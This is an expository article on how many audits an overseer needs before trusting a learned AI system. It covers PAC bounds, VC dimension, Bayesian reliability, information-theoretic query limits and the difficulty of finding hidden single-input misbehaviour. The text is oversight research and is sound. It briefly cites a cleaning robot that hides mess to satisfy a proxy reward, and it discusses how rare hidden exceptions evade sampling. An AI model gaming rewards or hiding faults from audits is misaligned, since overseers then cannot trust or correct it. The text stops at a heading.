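# How many observations an overseer needs before trusting a learned AI system

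## What it means to trust a system after a number of checks

A learned AI system gets its behaviour from training on examples or feedback, so no programmer has written down what it will do on each input. Its overseer has to judge it largely by watching what it does, but the system usually acts far more often than anyone can carefully check. Statisticians and learning theorists have worked out how far a limited number of observations can support such a judgement. The answer depends on what the overseer wants to be sure of, and often on how many different ways the system might behave.

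At the companies that build AI, checking already lags far behind output. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The researchers expect the volume of code to overwhelm human review long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand.

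Suppose a retailer trains an assistant on old case files to approve or reject refund claims, and it handles 20,000 claims a month. An auditor can establish the right decision on a claim by pulling the file, phoning the customer and checking the warehouse records, which takes most of an hour. The retailer pays for 200 audits a month, so 99% of decisions are never checked. The auditor is the *overseer*, the person, team or trusted program that judges a learned system's behaviour. Each audit is an *oversight query*, a costly check in which the overseer learns how the system behaves on an input or what the right behaviour there is. The number of queries is n. We assume for now that the auditor is always right.

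In this example, the retailer already has the assistant's decisions on file and pays to learn the right ones. In other cases, a tester may already know the right behavior, such as never revealing a password, and pay to run the system to find out whether it complies. The two cases are mathematically the same. An unknown function maps inputs to outputs, and each query gives its value at one input.

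AI safety researchers took up the problem in this form in 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues used the name "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the difficulty of training a system towards an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training run, so designers use signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, which a robot can also reduce by hiding the mess. They proposed studying learners that see their reward on only a small fraction of episodes but must do well on all of them.

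Querying is *passive* if those episodes come up at random and *active* if someone chooses them, often in the light of earlier answers. The retailer's auditor could draw 200 files at random, or could pick the kinds of claim that previous audits left in doubt. Active audits can reveal more about the assistant, but their simple average can mislead. An auditor who pulls only suspicious files and finds 30% of them wrong can't conclude that 30% of all decisions are wrong. Amodei and colleagues thought that in very simple control tasks a random 10% of episodes would quite likely do nearly as well as all of them, because the reward there has a very simple structure. Their reasoning is an informal version of the idea, made exact in learning theory, that fewer possibilities need fewer checks.

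Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, later used "scalable oversight" to mean supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. An overseer of such a system may be unable to judge a single answer, even with ample time. Counting checks makes sense under the 2016 meaning, where the overseer can judge any given answer but lacks the resources to judge them all.

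### Two tolerances and two kinds of guarantee

Suppose the retailer will accept one wrong decision in a hundred. The share of bad behaviour an overseer will accept is the *error tolerance* ε, here 0.01. Random audits can mislead, since the auditor may happen to draw 200 files that the assistant handled well. The overseer also sets a *failure probability* δ, the accepted chance that the procedure trusts a system whose error rate exceeds ε. With δ = 0.05, an assistant that errs on more than 1% of claims passes the audit at most one time in twenty. Learning theorists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", where δ quantifies "probably" and ε quantifies "approximately".

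δ describes the procedure, not the probability that an assistant which passed is bad. A retailer who tests only bad assistants will pass few of them, but every one that passes will be bad.

The promise made so far concerns an average. Write D for the distribution from which claims arrive, f(x) for the assistant's decision on claim x, and f\*(x) for the right decision. An *average guarantee* limits the error rate on that one distribution:

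P(f(x) ≠ f\*(x)) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

An *all-input guarantee* limits the error on every input. For yes/no decisions, it means f(x) = f\*(x) for all x; for numerical outputs, it means f(x) and f\*(x) never differ by more than a stated amount.

The difference is large in practice. An ε of 0.01 permits 200 wrong decisions a month, which could be scattered refunds of £15 or every claim above £5,000. For £15 refunds, a guarantee about the average is surely enough. But *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that good average behaviour gives little assurance if an attacker can push the system into a rare, unsafe state. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked for guarantees of the form "After a certain period,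 the system makes zero significant mistakes." They conceded that such demands may seem extreme in ordinary machine learning, but defended them for settings where one small mistake can be catastrophic.

### How many ways the system could behave

Before the first audit, the overseer already knows or assumes something about the system, or about the standard it should meet. Either can be treated as a function, and the *hypothesis class* H is the set of functions it could be, given this. *Expressiveness* is how many different behaviours H allows, and it can be measured in several ways.

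If H is finite, its size in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules it contains. This size depends on what the overseer assumes about the right rule, even when the claims stay the same. Suppose each claim comes with ten yes/no facts, such as whether there is a receipt and whether the account is more than a year old. If the overseer assumes that approval depends only on whether a single one of these facts holds, without knowing which, there are ten candidate rules, or about 3.3 bits. If the rule may require any set of the ten facts and ignore the rest, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, or 10 bits. If the rule could be anything, each of the 1,024 possible combinations of facts may lead to approval or rejection independently of the others, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, or 1,024 bits.

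Counting the possible rules doesn't work when a rule contains a continuous quantity. For example, a rule that rejects every claim at or above some amount a is very simple, but there are infinitely many such rules, one for each value of a. The *VC dimension*, named after the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, counts patterns of answers instead of rules. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a class of yes/no rules can produce every pattern of answers. A class that can do this is said to "shatter" the set.

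*Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) works through these threshold rules. A threshold of £40 rejects a £50 claim and a threshold of £60 approves it, so both answers are possible and the VC dimension is at least 1. With two claims, for £50 and £80, a threshold can approve both, reject both, or approve only the £50 claim, but no threshold approves only the £80 claim. The same is true of any two different amounts, so the VC dimension is exactly 1.

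A rule might instead reject claims for amounts between a and b, perhaps because fraud clusters there. With claims for £50 and £80, such a band can cover neither, either one alone, or both, so all four patterns are possible. With a third claim for £110, no band can cover £50 and £110 without also covering £80. Intervals therefore have VC dimension 2. Sutherland also shows that a linear rule on d numerical features, with a freely chosen cut-off, has VC dimension d + 1.

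A class needs at least 2ᵈ functions to produce all 2ᵈ patterns on d inputs, so the VC dimension of a finite class never exceeds its size in bits. It can be far smaller. Thresholds in whole pounds up to £1,000 come to about 10 bits and thresholds in pence to about 17, but both classes have a VC dimension of 1. A low VC dimension also limits how many patterns a class can produce on larger sets of inputs. Twenty claims for different amounts have 2²⁰ possible patterns, just over a million, of which thresholds produce 21 and intervals 211. More generally, Sutherland proves that once the number of inputs m exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of patterns grows no faster than mᵈ, up to a constant factor. Because of this bound, finitely many checks can constrain an infinite class.

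### Four questions about one assistant

"Can we trust it?" may mean any of four things, and expressiveness bears on them differently.

To measure how often the finished system errs, the retailer freezes the assistant and then draws claims at random. The share of wrong decisions is a single unknown number, which the auditor estimates much as a pollster estimates a vote share. The estimate is equally good however expressive the assistant is, from a one-line rule to a network with a trillion parameters.

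*Does a system selected with these same checks err?* Suppose the retailer tests a thousand candidate assistants on the same 50 audited claims and keeps one that got every claim right. A candidate that is wrong on a tenth of all claims has about one chance in 200 of a perfect score. If all thousand are that bad, about five will still get a perfect score, and the retailer will deploy one of them. A more expressive class increases this risk because it contains more functions that can pass by luck. Training also selects a function in this way, from a class far larger than a thousand. If the retailer then audits the chosen assistant on random claims that weren't used to select it, the problem is again one of checking a finished system.

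Checks may not settle which function a system has learned, because two rules can agree on every case so far and still differ on others. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. The network did remarkably well, but researchers then noticed that the Soviet tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, and that the network had learned to detect brightness. Its error rate would have stayed low on any number of photographs from the same collection, so measuring it could not have exposed the mistake. UK AISI make the general point that infinitely many functions can match a training set and differ elsewhere. The expressiveness of the function class matters most directly for this question, since singling out one function can take at least as many yes/no answers as the class has bits.

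An overseer can trust the system on a particular input if every rule that fits the audits gives the same decision there. Suppose the right rule is a threshold, and audits have found approval correct at £60 and rejection correct at £100. The threshold is then above £60 and no higher than £100. The overseer doesn't know exactly where, but does know the right decision at £40 and at £120, because every threshold in that range gives the same answer for those claims. At £80 the possible thresholds disagree, so the assistant's decision needs another audit. If the right rule might instead reject only a band of amounts, the overseer still knows the right decision at £40 but not at £120, since the band may end before £120. Allowing for a larger class of rules therefore does no harm at inputs where all the rules that fit the audits agree. Checking that they agree requires comparing them, which an opaque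 predictor does not allow.

### The assumption behind every bound

If the rule could be any function, the two audits establish only the decisions at £60 and £100. For any unaudited combination of the ten facts, half of the functions that fit the audits approve it and half reject it, however many audits there have been. Without an assumption about the class of possible rules, no number of checks justifies confidence in a particular unchecked decision.

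Random auditing of a finished system avoids this trouble because it assumes nothing about H, but it does assume that future claims come from the same distribution D as the audited ones. That assumption fails once customers learn which claims get through, because they will change what they submit. Taylor and colleagues give a similar example of an enemy who starts disguising tanks once the detector is in use, and note that spammers already adapt their messages to spam filters. Every bound on n requires an assumption about H or D, and many require assumptions about both. Taylor and colleagues judged the usual assumptions of active learning, a very simple class or a known and stable distribution, "far too strong" for general use.

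The bounds are still useful. Vanessa Kosoy, who first set out a research programme for AI alignment based on learning theory in 2018, defends the approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) by arguing that a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Kosoy also lists as an open problem that the true environment will usually lie outside the hypothesis class, since a learner can work only with hypotheses simple enough to compute with. The refund rules illustrate this kind of error. If the right rule rejects only amounts from £90 to £110 but the overseer assumes a threshold, the overseer will regard rejection at £120 as settled after two audits, even though £120 should be accepted. The procedure will not prompt an audit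 at that amount as long as the overseer keeps the threshold assumption.

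## Checking a finished system on random inputs

Suppose the retailer freezes its refund assistant, and the auditor then draws claims at random. If the assistant errs on a share p of claims, each audit comes up clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent audits all come up clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant worse than the tolerance, with p > ε, therefore passes with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The auditor wants that probability to be at most δ. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), it is enough that

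n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this gives 300 audits, and solving 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 exactly gives 299. The retailer's 200 audits a month are too few, because an assistant that errs on 1% of claims has a 13% chance of passing all 200. At 95% confidence, 200 audits with no errors show only that the error rate is below about 1.5%.

At 95% confidence the count is always about 3/ε, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean checks, or 1,250 years of the retailer's audits. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer audits than tightening the tolerance. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the count from 299 to 688, while a tolerance ten times stricter requires ten times as many audits.

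The test often fails good systems. An assistant that errs on 0.5% of claims is well within the tolerance, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 audits without an error. The auditor can instead allow a few errors, since 473 audits with at most one error, or 628 with at most two, give the same guarantee. The auditor has to choose the rule before the first audit, because discarding every failed batch of 299 and drawing another will eventually pass an assistant that errs on 1% of claims, after about twenty batches on average.

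### Why expressiveness drops out

This derivation doesn't use the hypothesis class because, once the assistant is frozen, random audits behave like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias p. The volume of claims doesn't matter either, so 299 audits are as informative about 20 million claims a month as about 20,000.

The argument requires the draws to be independent of the system, so the retailer must freeze the assistant before drawing the claims. The draws must also be independent of one another. If the auditor takes 299 claims from one afternoon and most concern the same faulty kettle, the retailer learns little about how the assistant handles other claims. Correlation can do more harm than reducing the effective sample size. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor has weak prior evidence and allows for correlated outcomes, a longer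 clean run can lower the confidence a cautious assessor should have. A system slightly worse than the target could also produce a long clean run if its successes tend to come in streaks.

### When the checks also choose the system

Now suppose the retailer has M candidate assistants, audits the same n claims for all of them, and deploys one with a perfect score. Any particular candidate with an error rate above ε gets a perfect score with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that at least one bad candidate does so is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ. This step is the *union bound*. Setting the result to at most δ gives

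n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A thousand candidates need 991 audits at the same ε and δ, about three times as many as a single candidate. Each doubling of M adds one bit to the size of the class and requires ln 2/ε more audits, or about 69. A class of 1,000 bits needs about 69,600 audits.

The bound holds whichever candidate the retailer picks and however it searches for one, so it also covers training. But it can require impractically many audits. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters could be any of 2 to the power of 16 trillion functions, for which the formula gives about a quadrillion audits. The union bound is often very loose because it counts every function as a separate chance to be fooled, even when many of them behave almost identically.

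The retailer needs far fewer observations if it trains the assistant on whatever data it likes and then audits the result on 299 fresh claims. If the assistant fails, the developers can try again with a new version. By the union bound, allowing up to 20 attempts takes 600 audits per attempt. The developers can reuse the same 600 claims, provided they learn only that an attempt failed. If they see which claims the assistant got wrong, they can train the next version on those claims, and its score on them will no longer be a reliable measure of its accuracy.

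For an infinite class ln M is useless, and the VC dimension d takes its place. The proof imagines that the auditor draws a second batch of n claims. A rule with an error rate above ε would probably get at least εn/2 of them wrong. If it made no errors in the first batch, then all its errors happened to land in the second, and a random shuffle of the 2n claims between the batches would produce that split with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). The class can produce at most a constant times nᵈ patterns of answers on those 2n claims, so the union bound can run over patterns instead of rules. Solving for n gives

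n ≥ C · (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class. The term d ln(1/ε) stands in for ln M. It is the logarithm of nᵈ, with n itself of order 1/ε. The term ln(1/δ) is the price of confidence, and because it is added to the first term, a rich class doesn't make confidence any dearer. Dividing by ε has the same effect as before, since errors that are half as common take twice as long to show up.

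The general proof uses loose constants, so the VC bound is a better guide to how n grows with d than to the value of n. For thresholds, where d = 1, the bound gives about 3,630 audits at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, but a direct argument shows that 368 are enough. A threshold that fits every audit can err on more than 1% of claims only if no audit fell in the 1% of claims just above the true threshold, or none fell in the 1% just below. The chance of either is at most 2 × 0.99ⁿ, which is less than 0.05 when n = 368.

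This all assumes that some candidate gets every audit right. If even the best one makes mistakes, the retailer needs *uniform convergence*, which means that the error rate on the audits is close to the true error rate for every function in the class simultaneously. A standard inequality for averages, combined with the union bound, shows that (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²) audits keep every gap below ε. Because ε is squared, this takes many more audits. Measuring one fixed assistant's error rate to within a percentage point takes about 18,400 audits, and doing so for every function in a 1,000-bit class takes about 3.5 million.

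### A whole deployment without a failure

For some systems even one failure is too many, and the overseer wants to know how likely the next N uses are to be free of them. This requires a prior distribution over p. The simplest choice treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule turns that uniform prior into the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over it gives

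P(next N trials are clean) = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

When N = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). When N = n, it is about one half, so a system with a clean record has about even odds of making no errors over the same number of future trials. For 95% confidence, n + 1 must be at least 19N, or about 19 clean past trials for every future one. The retailer would need 380,000 clean audits to be 95% sure of a month without a wrong decision.

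The number is this large because the requirement is much stricter, not because the prior is uniform. Under the same prior, 299 clean audits give a 95% probability that p is below 1%, which matches the earlier calculation.

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed a common requirement in civil aviation of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Working in continuous time, they found that for an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

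Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Running tests faster than real time helps with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. But they pointed out that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. The retailer's auditor has this problem. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011)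 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt by then was whether the simulation, and the program that judges the answers, could be trusted.

Repairing a system as it fails doesn't remove the limit. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed in 1993, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall an earlier result that keeping the failure on the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than starting a fresh count after the fix. In their example,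 under a uniform prior, a single failure raises the required number of trials from 4,602 to 9,229.

### What a better prior buys

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. If they could justify a prior that favours low error rates, they would need fewer trials. But when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and people tend to choose one for mathematical convenience. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is designed to avoid this problem. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only beliefs that evidence can support, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then finds the prior that gives the most pessimistic conclusion while still fitting those beliefs.

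This caution can require many more trials. In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean trials to be 99% confident that the next 46 will be clean. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes nothing about how probability is distributed within each range, the number rises to 46,861.

The savings come from a strong belief that the system may have no relevant faults at all. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, let P be the prior probability of this. They proved that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate q, which makes the chance of N more clean trials after n clean ones

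[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᴺ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The worst value of q is intermediate, because with a high q the clean record would already have all but ruled out a faulty system, and with a very low q the faults would hardly matter. With P = 0.5, a clean record implies at least an 83% probability of an equally long clean future, and with P = 0.9 at least 97%. By the same formula, a 90% prior gives 95% confidence in a clean future about three times as long as the past, while the uniform prior gives that confidence for a future only a nineteenth as long as the past.

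This probability never falls below P, however long the deployment. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) that this explains how aircraft certification can work. A successful type of airliner may make 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights, but it makes perhaps a thousand test flights before certification. Those test flights can support confidence in the first six months of service with a small fleet. If that fleet has no failures, its record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how quickly a fleet can grow on this basis without the risk exceeding a chosen limit, though the early passengers still bear the risk that the prior was wrong.

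A 90% prior that a learned system is free of faults is hard to justify. The retailer's assistant almost certainly gets some claims wrong, so the probability that it has no faults is close to zero. A high prior makes sense only for a narrower kind of failure, such as paying out more than the customer spent, and even then it needs support from evidence besides the clean record. Zhao and colleagues note that machine learning rules out most established ways of getting such evidence. They suggest relying on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, which engineers could build without machine learning and verify by conventional means.

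Self-driving cars show how much the prior matters. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues report that 95% confidence in matching them takes 275 million miles without a death, or 69 million for an assessor who begins 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than American drivers. Driving the larger distance would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving (Strigini, 2021). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had reported 271 million miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Those miles would count toward the requirement only if the same software had driven them all without a death, but developers typically update their vehicles during road testing, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

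### When the inputs change

Every count so far applies only to the distribution that the checks came from. If the mix of claims later changes, but no kind of claim becomes more than k times as common as it was, the assistant's error rate can grow at most k-fold, from ε to kε. To keep the error rate below 1% after a tenfold shift, the retailer must first establish that it is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean audits instead of 299. If a kind of claim appears that was absent before, k is infinite and the audits give no guarantee about it.

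Old evidence becomes less useful even when conditions change for the better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter evidence has less and less effect.

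The mix of errors matters as well as the mix of inputs. If a refund log records errors only as "wrong", an overseer can't tell whether the system paid a fraudster or refused an honest customer, though the second may be far worse for the retailer. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the same problem in software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. They found that records that don't separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously.

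Some guarantees in learning theory don't assume a fixed distribution. In *online learning*, a system repeatedly predicts an answer, learns the right one and adjusts. For some hypothesis classes, its total number of mistakes stays small even if an adversary chooses the inputs. But the bound doesn't restrict when those mistakes happen, so one of them could fall on the most important decision the system ever makes. An overseer who can't accept that risk has to find out which function the system is computing, or at least how it behaves on the inputs that matter.

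## How many answers it takes to tell possible systems apart

An overseer can find out which function a system is computing by listing the possible functions and using each answer to rule some of them out. The overseer can use information theory to measure how much uncertainty remains after each answer and to calculate the minimum number of answers needed to identify the function.

Suppose the overseer gives each function f in the hypothesis class a probability p(f) of being the true function, F. Learning that f is the true one yields log₂(1/p(f)) bits of information, which is 1 bit if f had probability 1/2 and 10 bits if it had probability 1/1,024. The *entropy* of F, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948, is the average of this quantity over the class:

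Ent(F) = Σ p(f) log₂(1/p(f)).

If M functions are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ M, the size of the class in bits. The entropy is lower if the overseer already favours some functions over others. For example, four functions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits instead of 2.

The *mutual information* between F and an answer A is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce the entropy of F:

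I(F; A) = Ent(F) − Ent(F | A),

where Ent(F | A) is the entropy that remains, averaged over the possible answers. For the answers to a set of queries, this quantity is their *information gain*. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the amount by which knowing F would reduce the uncertainty about A. A yes/no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so it can't carry more than 1 bit about F.

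It follows that n yes/no answers carry at most n bits, even if the overseer chooses each query in the light of earlier answers. Identifying one of M equally likely functions therefore takes

n ≥ log₂ M.

Counting leads to the same result. There are 2ⁿ possible records of n yes/no answers, and the overseer needs a different record for each function, so telling 1,024 functions apart takes at least 10 queries. For a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters, the minimum is 16 trillion queries if every setting of the parameters gives a different function.

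### When the overseer may be wrong

The minimum falls only slightly if the overseer may name the wrong function with a small probability δ. The standard tool here is *Fano's inequality*, named after the information theorist Robert Fano. Suppose the overseer collects some answers and then makes a best guess. The remaining uncertainty about F has two parts. One is whether the guess is right, which is worth at most h(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)) bits. The other arises only when the guess is wrong, and concerns which of the other M − 1 functions is the true one. The answers must supply everything else, so for M equally likely functions

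I(F; answers) ≥ log₂ M − h(δ) − δ log₂(M − 1).

With M = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of Fano's inequality is 9.2 bits, so the overseer still needs at least ten yes/no answers. If the answers are always correct, counting gives a stronger result. Nine answers can produce only 512 different records, so the overseer can name at most 512 of the 1,024 functions and will be right at most half the time. Fano's inequality is more useful when each answer provides much less than one bit of information, either because the auditor sometimes errs or because the available queries split the class unevenly.

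An overseer can save far more queries by accepting a function close to the true one. It takes 17 queries to tell apart the 100,000 possible thresholds in pence up to £1,000. If the overseer only needs to know the threshold to within £10, there are 100 groups to distinguish, which takes seven queries.

### Choosing the next query

An overseer can reach the minimum of log₂ M only if nearly every query yields a full bit. This suggests choosing as the next query the available input with the largest *expected information gain*, which is the mutual information between F and the answer at that input, given the answers so far.

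Suppose the retailer's correct policy is to reject claims at or above a threshold, which is equally likely to be any multiple of £100 from £100 to £800. There are eight possible rules, so identifying the correct one takes 3 bits of information. The auditor can look up the right decision for a claim of £450 or for one of £150.

| | £450 claim | £150 claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules that approve it | 4 | 7 |
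| Rules that reject it | 4 | 1 |
| Entropy left if approval is right | 2 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Entropy left if rejection is right | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Average entropy left | 2 bits | 2.46 bits |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |

The £150 claim has a one in eight chance of identifying the threshold immediately. Otherwise, it rules out only one threshold, which provides 0.19 bits of information. After the £450 claim, the auditor can halve the list twice more and always finishes in three queries. Starting with the £150 claim takes 3.5 queries on average, even if the auditor chooses every later query optimally.

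When each function gives a definite yes or no, the expected information gain depends only on how evenly the query divides the remaining probability, so the rule is to choose the most even split available. With 1,024 possible thresholds, this is an ordinary binary search, which takes exactly ten queries.

### Hidden exceptions

In some classes, no input splits the possible functions evenly. Suppose the overseer knows that the assistant decides correctly on all but one of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no facts about a claim, but doesn't know which one is the exception. The possible functions then form a *hidden-exception class*, a set of M functions that each match a safe baseline except on one input, different for each function, where they misbehave.

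There are again 1,024 functions and 10 bits to learn. But whichever combination the overseer tests first, 1,023 of the functions behave correctly there and one does not. The expected information gain is

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × log₂(1,024/1,023) ≈ 0.011 bits.

A correct decision rules out only one function. After 512 correct decisions, half the functions remain, so the overseer still has 9 of the 10 bits to learn. Finding the exception takes about 512 queries on average and 1,023 at worst, because by then only one combination is untested and the exception must be there.

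Accepting a 5% chance of error barely reduces the number of queries needed. An overseer who has not found the exception after n queries can guess, so the overall chance of being right is (n + 1)/1,024, which reaches 95% at 972 queries. Fano's inequality gives a similar figure if the overseer counts the information the queries actually provide instead of allowing one bit for each. After n queries, the exception has been found with probability n/1,024, and otherwise log₂(1,024 − n) bits of uncertainty remain. The inequality then requires at least 907 queries.

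The 1,024 thresholds and the 1,024 hidden exceptions have the same size in bits and the same VC dimension. That dimension is 1 for the hidden exceptions because no function in the class misbehaves on two inputs. Identifying a threshold takes ten queries, but identifying a hidden exception can take 1,023, so neither measure determines how many queries are needed. That number depends on how evenly the available inputs can split the class.

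The overseer may also want to allow for an assistant with no exception. Adding this safe baseline to the class raises the worst case to 1,024 queries, because an assistant that passes on 1,023 combinations might still fail on the last one. The *star number* is the size of the largest such pattern in a class.

Such patterns occur in ordinary classes of rules. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), Dasgupta considered linear rules on two features, with m data points around a circle. A straight line can separate any one point from the rest, or miss them all. If the true rule labels every point negative, the overseer has to check all m points to be sure.

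Most rules in that class are much easier to identify. A straight line separates one arc of the circle from the rest. If the arc is long, a few well-spaced queries will land inside it, and binary search can then find its two ends. An exception that covers only a short arc takes many more queries to find, but Dasgupta showed that if the true rule is equally likely to be any in the class, the average number of queries grows only as the logarithm of m.

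A single exception may not matter to every overseer. If the 1,024 combinations of facts are equally common, it affects about 0.1% of claims. An overseer who will accept errors on 1% of claims, and who is sure that there is at most one exception, can trust the assistant without querying it. Searching for the exception is necessary only if the overseer wants a guarantee that covers every input.

### What greedy choice guarantees

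Choosing the most informative query at each step is a *greedy* strategy, because the overseer looks only one answer ahead. Finding the best overall strategy would mean comparing whole trees of possible queries and answers, which is usually impractical. Dasgupta proved a limit on how much the shortcut can cost. If the best strategy takes Q\* queries on average, greedy choice takes at most

4 Q\* ln(1/p_min),

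where p_min is the probability of the least likely function. With M equally likely functions this is 4 Q\* ln M, or about 28 times the best possible average when M = 1,024.

The proof starts from the fact that if some strategy finishes in Q\* queries on average, at least one available query must be expected to eliminate roughly 1/Q\* or more of the probability. The greedy query is expected to eliminate at least as much. To extend this argument to later steps, Dasgupta needed a measure of a query's value that never rises as the list of candidates shrinks.

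The expected amount of probability eliminated has this property. In the threshold example, its value for the £150 claim falls from 0.22 at the start to 0.125 once the auditor knows that the threshold is either £100 or £200. Information gain doesn't have the property, since it rises from 0.54 bits to 1 bit for the same claim.

Golovin and Krause (2010) turned this pattern of diminishing returns into a general theory in *Adaptive Submodularity*. A problem is *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of any further step never increases as observations accumulate. The theory also covers tasks such as placing sensors one at a time when some may fail. For identifying a function, the current version of their theorem guarantees that greedy choice is within a factor of (ln(1/p_min) + 1)² of optimal, or about 63 for 1,024 equally likely functions. An earlier version had an unsquared logarithm,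 but in 2017 Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in its proof.

The squared version also has problems, at least when some queries take more effort than others. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a case with four tests in which the theorem implies that greedy choice is optimal, but it takes 15% more effort than the best order. Three of the tests take little effort. Two of these cover different ground, while the third overlaps with both. All three look equally good at first, so a greedy tester may begin with the overlapping one and waste part of the effort spent on it.

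*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) gives a sounder guarantee when observations have unequal costs. For M equally likely functions, the expected cost is at most 4(1 + ln(M − 1)) times the lowest possible, or about 32 times when M = 1,024. A retailer could use this guarantee if some audits take a phone call and others a trip to the warehouse.

These factors are upper limits, and greedy choice often does much better. But it can do badly when the probabilities are very unequal. Dasgupta describes classes of 2n + 1 functions where the best strategy averages fewer than three queries and greedy choice averages at least n/2, which is fifty queries for 201 functions. A greedy overseer can miss the best query because it doesn't consider that a query that splits the class unevenly may make later queries more effective.

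These guarantees only compare greedy choice with the best strategy for the same class, and even the best strategy can need many queries. In the hidden-exception class, greedy choice is optimal because every order of testing is equally good, yet it still averages about 512 queries. Dasgupta proved a similar result for functions that are positive on exactly d of m inputs. With d = 2 and m = 1,024, there are about 524,000 such functions, so identifying one takes about 19 bits, and the VC dimension is only 2. Yet every strategy needs at least 128 queries on average. With such a class, an overseer can use fewer queries only by accepting a weaker guarantee, finding other evidence that narrows the class, or using a more informative kind of query.

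### Confirming a hypothesis and rejecting it

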